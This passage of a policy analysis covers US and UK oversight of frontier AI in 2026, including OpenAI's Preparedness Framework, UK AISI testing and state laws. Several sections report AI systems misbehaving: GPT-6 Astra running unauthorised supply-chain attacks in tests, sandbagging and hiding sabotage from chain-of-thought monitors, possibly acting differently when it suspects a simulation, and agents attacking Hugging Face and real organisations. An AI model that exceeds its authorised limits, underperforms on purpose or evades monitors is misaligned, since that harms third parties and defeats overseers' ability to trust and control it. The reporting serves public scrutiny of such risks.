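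Under the order, the 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, although press accounts usually describe them as a review before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to a group of banks on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government's access would start on 1 September at the earliest. The order does not address the month between the two releases or specify what happens if the testers find something alarming.

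Section 3(c) bars reading the section as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, calls this a stark contradiction. It probably was one as policy, but the two measures are legally compatible, because section 3(c) limits only what section 3 authorises, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing statutory powers.

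Section 5 also provides that nobody can enforce the order against the government in court. If officials kept a model for 40 days, or treated the voluntary review as compulsory, a developer would have to sue under some other law.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order, according to Fortune. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said that safety frameworks should continue to develop through "democratic institutions".

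### Thirteen days between preview and launch

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 models to the public on 26 June, but that day it released them only to a small group of partners. In a statement quoted by the Center for American Progress, the company said it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities, and the government had asked it to begin with a limited preview. It had also told officials about the partners' participation. Chief executive Sam Altman called the change "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI was working with the government to make the models generally available as fast as it could.

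*From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk-intelligence firm RANE, reports that OpenAI also objected to the arrangement. OpenAI did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", but thought cooperation was the best way to get a wider release. RANE describes the partners as vetted by the federal government. OpenAI's own wording suggests less government control, since a company can tell officials who is on a list without letting them remove anyone. It is therefore unclear how much control officials had.

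According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

On the public evidence, the request had no legal force and OpenAI could lawfully have refused it. OpenAI called it a request, and no agency has published an order to the company. Executive Order 14409 could not have made the request binding, since it disclaims any licensing power. The order's framework was also still five weeks from completion, and its text covers the period before trusted partners receive a model. The partners already had GPT-5.6, and only the public release was pending.

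OpenAI had an obvious reason to comply. Fable 5 had been offline for two weeks under the export-control order, and the Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI took note. That inference is reasonable, but OpenAI has not confirmed it, and a company that sells to the government has other reasons to stay on good terms with it. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests that developers probably calculated that resisting would harm them more than complying. She also points out that the process had no published criteria or defined timelines. OpenAI therefore had no public rule for what would end the preview, or when.

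### The unpublished framework

The administration met its 1 August deadline. Two days later, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Some developers got a preview, but *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out. A coalition of groups from the left and the right has called for the framework's publication. Their complaint is commercial as well as democratic, because developers that know the rules have an advantage in planning releases over competitors that don't.

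Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked for the text on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records, with listed exemptions. It sued in federal court in Washington on 1 September, according to *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* (Berg, 2026). The group also wanted the names of the trusted partners and any record of the legal authority behind the framework.

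The government answered on 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a report on a small news site, describes the letter and its index of records. The Office of the National Cyber Director withheld all 30 records, 60 pages in total. They include a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, and a 24 May draft of an executive order on AI security. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

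The government claimed three exemptions for the framework itself, covering classified information, information that another statute protects, and privileged communications within the government. The first is plausible for the details of NSA tests. But a White House spokesperson, quoted in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*, had defended withholding even unclassified material, which suggests that parts of the framework may not be classified. The government nonetheless claimed in its letter that it could not separate out anything fit to release. The exemption for internal communications also seems hard to apply to terms that officials have already shown to companies. A judge may still order some of the document released.

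According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the framework was still unpublished on 13 October. There is no sign that the White House has published it since the refusal on 30 October, so the June order remains the best public guide to its contents.

| Subject | What the June order settles | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The NSA director decides, using a classified test of cyber capability | What result makes a model "covered" |
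| Evaluators | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA design the process | Who runs the tests, and whether CAISI has a formal role |
| Deadline | Up to 30 days of access before release to trusted partners | Whether officials can ask for more, and whether any limit applies before public launch |
| Appeal | The order creates no right that a court could enforce | Whether a developer can contest a designation or a finding |
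| Foreign governments | Nothing | Whether a developer may share a covered model with them |

Conner's question about foreign governments matters most to the UK. UK AISI tests frontier models by agreement with developers, many of them American. If the framework restricts sharing, UK AISI could need the US government's permission to evaluate an unreleased model, even if the developer is willing.

### Could the president make review compulsory?

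Ball and Frazier argued on 5 May that the administration lacked authority to make developers submit models for vetting. Just Security agrees and expects courts would quickly block any attempt. Testing that claim requires examining the statutes a president might use.

**The Defense Production Act** of 1950 lets the government direct private industry for national defence. President Biden relied on it in 2023 for AI testing requirements, in an order that President Trump rescinded in 2025. Ball and Frazier examine three of its parts, or titles.

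Title I lets the president put defence contracts first. A president could perhaps use this power to get the military an early copy of a model, but it would not stop the company from selling the model to everyone else. Title I also lets the president allocate materials and services, but the Act limits when this power can be used to control general distribution in the civilian market. The president would first have to find, among other things, that the material was scarce and essential to defence. Software that a company can serve to millions of people is unlikely to count as scarce, although the computing power behind it might.

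Title III lets the government offer loans, grants and other incentives to produce critical goods. The government can use it to pay a developer to cooperate, but not to punish one that declines.

Title VII is the closest fit, because it lets the government collect information from companies, including by taking testimony and inspecting their books and property. Commerce uses it to assess the country's industrial base. A broad reading might cover test results a developer already has. Ball and Frazier think the title does not easily cover handing over the model itself, because Congress meant it to help administer the rest of the Act. Even under the broad reading, the government could learn about a model but would gain no power to delay its release.

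**The International Emergency Economic Powers Act**, the 1977 law in the tariff case, also lets a president block or prohibit certain transactions in an emergency. Ball and Frazier dismiss it as a stretch that courts would probably reject, and the Act's terms mostly support them. It covers dealings in which a foreign country or national has an interest, so a president might use it to bar a developer from selling access to users in a hostile state. It is much harder to use against an American company offering a model to American customers. The emergency must also concern a threat that comes largely from abroad, so the government would have to cite foreign hackers, not the developer, as the threat. A developer could also invoke the Act's protection for informational materials. Nothing in the Act is designed to make a company submit a product for testing.

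Ball and Frazier also briefly dismiss the Communications Act of 1934. They are more hopeful about the Homeland Security Act, though it would help potential victims rather than restrict the model. If CISA's director finds that a specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently, the agency can draw on a response and recovery fund to help public and private bodies find and fix weaknesses. Ball and Frazier would combine this with two or three weeks of voluntary testing by CAISI before a launch, so that the government could prepare for a dangerous model even without the power to delay its release.

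Their argument appeared more than five weeks before Commerce used export controls on Anthropic, and they did not consider those controls. An export order does not require a developer to submit anything for review, so the claim that the administration cannot compel an examination before a domestic release still looks right under present statutes. But the order against Anthropic, though its legal basis is contestable, took two models off the market in an evening. The administration may therefore be able to stop a release even if it cannot compel a review, and a developer deciding whether to "volunteer" will consider that too.

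### Licensing in practice, or a security review

Critics with quite different politics describe the government's actions in nearly the same way. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentary published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, calls the June order a de facto involuntary licensing regime. The Center for American Progress concedes that no single step creates a licensing system but argues that the steps together amount to one. Axios' newsletter *AI+ Government* uses the phrase "shadow AI policy" for a series of government interventions, made without clear rules, in particular companies.

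It is fair to describe the review of GPT-5.6 as licensing, because OpenAI waited for the government's answer and launched the model the day after officials reportedly approved it. In some ways the company was worse off than an applicant for a real licence, who would normally have criteria to meet and a way to appeal. A licence also gives its holder some protection afterwards, but Commerce restricted Fable 5 three days after launch even though, by one account, officials had approved it before its release.

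On the other hand, a developer that refuses to take part breaks no law, and GPT-5.6 was a single launch under an improvised process that predated the framework. This is weak evidence for a permanent regime. The seven pages dated 31 July might settle the question, which is one reason to publish them.

The Center for American Progress worries most about favouritism. In its hypothetical examples, officials give one political party's national committee early access to a model and refuse the other, or hold back one company's release while a competitor with ties to the president's family goes ahead. The James Madison Institute similarly fears that officials could use compulsory review to hold back models and extract political concessions. RANE is more concerned that delays could slow American companies and help Chinese competitors.

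There are still good reasons to review models in private. If a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, defenders need time to fix them before attackers get the model. Publishing the tests would show attackers what the government considers hard to defend, and might let developers train models to score well without making them safer. Developers may also refuse to hand over an unreleased product if its details could leak to competitors, which is why the June order provides for confidentiality and intellectual property protection.

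De Mooy accepts that security review before release is reasonable in principle, but she objects to secret rules and points to older export controls as a model. For decades the government published the encryption strength or computing performance at which controls applied but kept its assessment methods classified. It could likewise publish a capability or computing threshold for AI and keep the NSA's test attacks secret.

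This would address much of the government's stated concern, because a company can know that it should submit a model without knowing how the NSA will test it. But hacking ability is harder to measure than the length of an encryption key. A threshold based on training compute would be easier to apply but could miss a small model unusually good at hacking. Even with an imperfect public threshold, smaller developers would know more than they do now.

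Despite its criticism, the Center for American Progress also accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model quickly. It wants Congress to grant a clear, temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. Several bills now in Congress would write review or emergency restrictions into law.

### The accord, the task force and the December deadlines

By late September the White House had moved towards self-regulation. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September is a one-page document that sets out four layers of control within each company. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists them:

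- controls during training and deployment that track a model's behaviour in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep it from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes problems
- an outside auditor that checks them independently
- an independent committee of the board that reads the audit reports and makes sure the company acts on them

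This covers more kinds of danger than the June order, which concerns only cyber capability. But none of the four layers gives the government a role in release decisions. The company hires the auditor, and the reports go to its own board. Baker Botts mentions critics who question how strict and clear the controls are. Some developers have not signed.

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism for the accord. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a start. If a company broke its public promise, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might have grounds for a deception case under consumer-protection law. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has already opened an investigation into several leading AI companies.

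On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) names its leaders as Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, Ferguson, Emil Michael of the Defense Department and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Trump linked the group to the accord, but El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing in the material released by then that gave the group a role in enforcing the pledge.

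The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It has 120 days to report, so its deadline is in February 2027. It also commissioned a study from the president's council of science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models. The reported charter proposes examining whether developers should have a legal duty to notify the government of security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). The Force can recommend such a duty, but a general one would probably need an act of Congress. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticised the initiative for lacking a lasting strategy authorised by Congress.

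Officials from the task force met representatives of the six signatories on 3 December and agreed the first dates. The Reuters report *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026) gives the details from the White House statement.

| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety; announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
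| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls; aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The wording is weakest for the board committee, which the companies only "will aim" to convene. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that the meeting "adds heft" to a still nonbinding agreement. The dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but the accord sets no penalty for missing them. A signatory without an auditor on 1 January can still release its next model.

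## OpenAI's release decisions on GPT-6 Astra and UK testing

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed in its highest risk category for hacking ability. It made the decision under a policy it had written itself. UK AISI, the British government's testing body, had examined the model before release and found that it sometimes attacked targets it was not permitted to attack. UK AISI could tell OpenAI and the public about this, but no UK law let it delay the release.

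### High and Critical models

The second version of the policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), deals with severe harm, which means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three abilities that could lead to harm on that scale: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical.

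| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| General meaning | The model significantly increases an existing danger | The model creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent |
| Test for hacking ability | It removes a bottleneck to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | It finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out novel attacks on such targets from a general goal |
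| During development | OpenAI needs strong security controls, and needs safeguards against misbehaviour by the model before large-scale internal use | OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls for this level |
| Before release | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | The same test applies, and it covers development too |

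Before a release, staff run automated tests and send a report on the model's capabilities to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from across the company. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, staff write a second report on the planned safeguards and the risk that remains, and the group recommends release, more testing or stronger protection. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision.

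The advisory group cannot block a release. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair, may reject its advice, and may decide without consulting it.

The standard for release is also loose. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that a rule to "sufficiently" minimise a risk could be applied to any level of danger and tells a reader very little. OpenAI lists the kinds of evidence it might use, such as testers' attempts to get round the safeguards, but calls the list illustrative. An outsider could check whether the company had followed the procedure, but would find it hard to prove that the safeguards fell short.

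### From 7 August to the release

OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on 7 August, while Astra was still in development. The company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in the model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It also began monitoring every use in which the model takes actions on its own, and promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

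Other work on Astra continued. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI said that some training and testing already met the new requirements, while a significant number of other jobs remained paused. The company had also stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI later said that the two-week pause followed the July intrusion at Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents, so the Preparedness Framework was not the main reason for it.

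OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. The company still judged its safeguards sufficient for release. Its evidence included a test in which people or programs tried to trick the model into helping with forbidden hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous leading model. OpenAI had restarted the large training run on 28 August, four days before the announcement.

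OpenAI probably followed the wording of its own rule about halting development. The rule applies to a model that has reached Critical, and in early August OpenAI had neither confirmed that nor ruled it out. The framework calls for extra safeguards when a model is only forecast to reach Critical, and OpenAI added them. By the time it confirmed the rating, it had also described the protections it thought a Critical model needed. But OpenAI wrote that standard and decided that it had met it within 25 days. In 2025 it had said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, yet on 18 August it was still describing an update as future work.

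The release on 3 September mainly restricted what users could do with the model. According to OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), selected organisations received it first, and paying ChatGPT users and business customers were to follow over the following days. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work, and more defenders were to join later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

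OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, reports that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading this reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being caught, and it sometimes hid acts of sabotage.

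OpenAI noted that these conditions were artificial and that Astra broke fewer safety rules overall. A commentary on LessWrong, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, calls several of the company's reassurances unjustified and treats some of the improved behaviour as a warning sign. That concern is reasonable, because a model that has learned to control its visible reasoning could look better behaved without being so.

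### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI explained its decisions on GPT-6 Astra in its own posts, but the account of GPT-6.1 Astra comes from the press. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the model's public release, planned for October. Reuters relayed the report in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, an Italian news report, links the decision to a fear that existing protections might not be enough for later models, but that appears to be its own interpretation.

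If the press account is right, the problem was more that the model exceeded its instructions than that it was too capable. The High and Critical levels measure what a model can do, and the framework has no threshold for how often a model may exceed its instructions. OpenAI treats that as a matter of safeguards, over which its leadership has wide discretion. It could therefore shelve GPT-6.1 without giving it a new rating, and could also have released it without breaking any numerical limit.

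The delay was short for the model family as a whole. OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra on the open market about two weeks before 1 December, according to *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a report by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber. That was roughly seven weeks after the reported decision on GPT-6.1.

### What UK AISI found

UK AISI tested Astra in a simulation, so no real systems were at risk. The classifiers that normally block harmful hacking were switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs, Astra went outside the scope of its task and completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra still carried out such attacks occasionally after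 the testers rewrote the instructions to make the limits explicit.

The 29.2% figure comes from one demanding setting with an important layer of protection removed, so it does not predict how often a customer would see such an attack. UK AISI's main reservation was that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently because of them. UK AISI still thought it possible that Astra would attempt the same attack outside a simulation.

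OpenAI had reported almost the opposite ranking on 1 September. In its own test, based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack off-limits systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Production safeguards were not blocking the models in that test either. Both results can be correct because the tasks were different. The difference is a strong practical argument for having a second tester, since someone who saw only OpenAI's figures could have concluded that Astra had stopped exceeding its limits. On 9 September OpenAI added a caution to the system card that observing no failures in a test does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

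UK AISI's post on the finding is dated 28 September, 25 days after the rollout began. Some of the result may have been public sooner, since a blog post by the security company Socket, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, discusses it alongside OpenAI's own test figures.

UK AISI published another result on 1 December, again after a release. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with modern defences. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both broke into the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. UK AISI had expected the network to remain a useful test for much longer, according to TRT Haber. It cautioned that the models had no safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position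 than intended. OpenAI replied that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter protections.

The government responded to that second result by warning potential victims. The National Cyber Security Centre, which advises UK organisations on computer security, urged them to revisit their risk assessments.

### What UK AISI could have done

After getting the Astra result, UK AISI could have asked OpenAI to wait or add protections, but it had no power to order the company to do anything. It could also have briefed ministers and the National Cyber Security Centre, or published a warning before the launch if its agreement with OpenAI allowed that.

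UK AISI describes its work with OpenAI and Anthropic as voluntary collaboration. Parliament has not given it the power to demand a model, see a company's internal tests or stop a release. A developer that disliked a finding could refuse access to its next model, which gives UK AISI some reason to be careful about how and when it publishes. But voluntary cooperation has given its staff access to a powerful model before launch, with the safeguards off. A company forced to cooperate might hand over only what the law required.

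Money is not the main constraint. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the equivalent US centre's budget at about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of UK AISI's, yet it was the US government that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June.

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 is the closest existing law to one that ministers could have used instead. It lets them review and, if necessary, block deals that give someone control over a company or an asset, where the deal could threaten national security. Assets include intellectual property, and the Act can apply to foreign deals with a sufficient link to the UK. In 2022 ministers used it to stop the University of Manchester licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. They could probably use it against a hostile buyer of a British AI laboratory.

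However, the Act does not apply when a developer releases its own model, because the developer is not acquiring anything. Ministers might conceivably review one customer's licence, because the Act can treat a right to use an asset as a form of control, but that would at most keep the model from that customer.

Other statutes have similar limits. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to break into computers, or to supply a tool believing that someone is likely to use it to do so. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that belief against a developer that had built safeguards, and a prosecution would not let the government review a model before launch. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the government make temporary emergency regulations, but only if an emergency has occurred or is about to occur, and a simulation result would be weak evidence of that.

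A new UK statute could apply to OpenAI because the company serves British customers, but it could not force OpenAI to withdraw a model in other countries. A company might still prefer to delay a release worldwide rather than only in Britain.

### The call for a bill and the government's position

On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator in its announcement *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). A week earlier, the government's *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) had listed no bill on frontier AI. A comprehensive bill would close the gap exposed by Astra only if it gave the regulator access to unreleased models and some power over their release. Parliament could pass a broad law on AI and human rights that gave the regulator neither.

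Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out the government's latest position on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, a panel of senior MPs. UK AISI, while not certain, had written to him that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight 'huge risks' of frontier AI* (2026) reports that he acknowledged the existing approach might not always be enough.

He wants countries to agree on four principles, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. People should be able to control AI systems and step in when they go wrong. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good. Liam Byrne, an MP who questioned him at the hearing, notes in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) that his own committee's report on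 AI safety had set out many of these principles two weeks earlier.

The third principle comes closest to giving UK AISI a firmer role, but Burnham did not make it a legal duty. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them UK AISI's help with independent evaluation. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said UK AISI would publish proposed international standards for discussion.

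Burnham's main goal is a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit, which Britain will host on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The summit is almost a year after his statement, whereas OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in under three months. A signed compact would not by itself bind a developer under UK law, because Parliament would still have to legislate.

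If UK AISI were given the power to demand models, it would also need to show that it could handle them safely. It has disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

### Speed, self-interest and promises

There is a good case for letting developers make these decisions. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the evening of 6 August and announced restrictions the next day, before most regulators could have opened a case. Its staff could also see results during training, when no UK authority had any right to see them, and could change both the model and its safeguards.

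OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. The company also delayed its largest training run and, if press reports are right, gave up a launch. This is evidence that a developer will sometimes put safety ahead of its schedule.

But the people who made those choices have a commercial interest in releasing models. The chief executive can overrule the safety group, and only the company's board can overrule him. OpenAI published much of its evidence, including results that reflected badly on Astra, but it selected the tests and decided how much evidence was enough. If it had judged the same evidence differently, nobody in the UK could have made it delay the release.

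A company can also change its promises. OpenAI's framework already allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must say publicly that it is doing so, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than its competitor.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's counterpart to the Preparedness Framework. The revision dropped a pledge to pause development of a model if adequate safeguards were not in place. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

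A serious argument for the change is that if one careful developer stops and the others continue, companies that take fewer precautions may take the lead. But under the new policy, Anthropic no longer promises to stop when it is in a close race, which is when a company feels the most pressure to cut corners. Outsiders who had relied on the old pledge had no obvious way to enforce it.

Some parts of company frameworks are becoming legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it meets requirements in California and the European Union. It said that its Preparedness Framework also contains practices beyond what the law requires. OpenAI can probably abandon those practices most easily. A rule that applied to every developer would weaken the competitive reason for abandoning them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles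 for such legislation in November, including mandatory risk assessments, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of development.

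## US state laws and Florida's suit against OpenAI

California was the first state to turn some of these company promises into legal duties when it enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. New York followed with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315. *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm WilmerHale, describes both as replicas of the California law. These statutes require developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but companies still decide whether to release a model.

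In September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside approval. He relied on general laws about deceptive marketing and dangerous products.

### What the state laws require

SB 53 covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties and all of its penalties apply only to "large frontier developers", meaning those that, together with their affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York lawmakers rewrote the RAISE Act in early 2026 to use nearly the same definitions.

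| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Over 10^26 operations and over $500 million in annual revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York |
| Before or at release | Publish a report on the model, with a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessment; have a published safety framework in place | Largely the same |
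| Incident reports | Within 15 days; within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours; within 24 hours for the same kind of imminent risk |
| Compulsory outside audit | None | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who enforces | Attorney general, through the courts | Attorney general, through the courts |
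| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer's framework must explain how it assesses such risks, both for internal use and for release. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from their internal use, so the state gets some information about models that haven't been released.

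A large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty, so its promises about how it will test a model have some legal force. But the company writes the framework and may weaken it later, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty per violation is also only 0.2% of the revenue threshold for being a large developer.

No official in California or New York can use these laws to refuse a release. A developer that published an alarming risk assessment and launched the model the same day would have met its duty to publish. The attorney general could sue over a missing report, a false statement or a broken commitment, but not simply because the model was too dangerous. As WilmerHale describes it, Illinois law also combines published frameworks with incident reports, and would not require official consent for a release.

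In September 2026, California added two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that set up state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Certification could help companies, courts or future lawmakers find a competent evaluator, but it does not by itself give that evaluator a veto over a model.

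### The release ban New York dropped

New York nearly adopted a stronger rule. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, in certain cases, such as when a model helped someone make biological weapons. Penalties would have been up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

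The developer would have made the first judgement about a model, and the attorney general could have gone to court if she thought that judgement was wrong. This would not have been a licence, because no official had to approve the model. But in such a case the court would have had to rule directly on the model's danger, which SB 53 does not require.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it. The amendments removed the ban, brought most of the text into line with California's and cut the penalties. They kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

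There was a reasonable case against the ban. Nobody has an agreed method for deciding when a model's risk of mass harm becomes unreasonable, and a developer could have learned the answer only by being sued. But courts routinely decide whether products are unreasonably dangerous, and a disclosure law gives them no way to act on what a company discloses. Without the ban, a state official who wants to stop a model has to find the authority elsewhere.

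### What Florida alleges and what it wants

Uthmeier sued five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman personally on 1 June 2026, in the state court for Highlands County. He did so after prosecutors had examined conversations between ChatGPT and the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in 2025. The ten counts in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) use several kinds of law:

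- **Deceptive and unfair trade practices.** Florida alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe and reliable, including for teenagers, while knowing that it was neither. It also alleges that OpenAI collected data from children under 13 without proper parental consent. The state's consumer-protection statute allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation.
- **Negligence and product liability.** The state calls ChatGPT a defective product that OpenAI tested too little and sold without adequate warnings.
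- **Fraudulent misrepresentation.** This count is about OpenAI's assurances to families that the product was safe for teenagers.
- **Public nuisance.** A state can ask a court to end a continuing harm to the health or safety of the community, and Florida says ChatGPT is one.

In June, Uthmeier asked for damages, penalties and permanent orders on marketing and children's data. He first asked the court to halt new models on 28 September, in a motion for a temporary injunction, an order that applies while a case is going on. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) lists six requests. The broadest would bar OpenAI from developing any AI model without "independent third-party guardrails and approval". Another would stop it from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida. The rest concern children's data, claims about safety, claims that ChatGPT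 has human attributes, and techniques that prolong conversations.

The attorney general's motion uses new material from the summer, citing the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and quoting the company's own leaders. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* reports that the motion quotes Paul Christiano, a new board member, who had written of "a meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Altman had told the UN Security Council that OpenAI "should not train models" without an extremely strong case that people could keep control of them.

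OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It also said it wanted rules for the whole industry rather than for one company. The pause weakens the argument that a judge must act urgently, but it doesn't resolve Florida's main complaint that OpenAI alone decides when to resume training.

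OpenAI will probably defend itself against Florida much as it has in separate suits that survivors and victims' families have brought over the university shooting. In those suits, it argues that a chatbot's owner is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). If the Florida judge accepted the second argument, the product-liability counts would probably fail, but the deceptive-advertising claims could continue.

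### What a judge must find before granting an injunction

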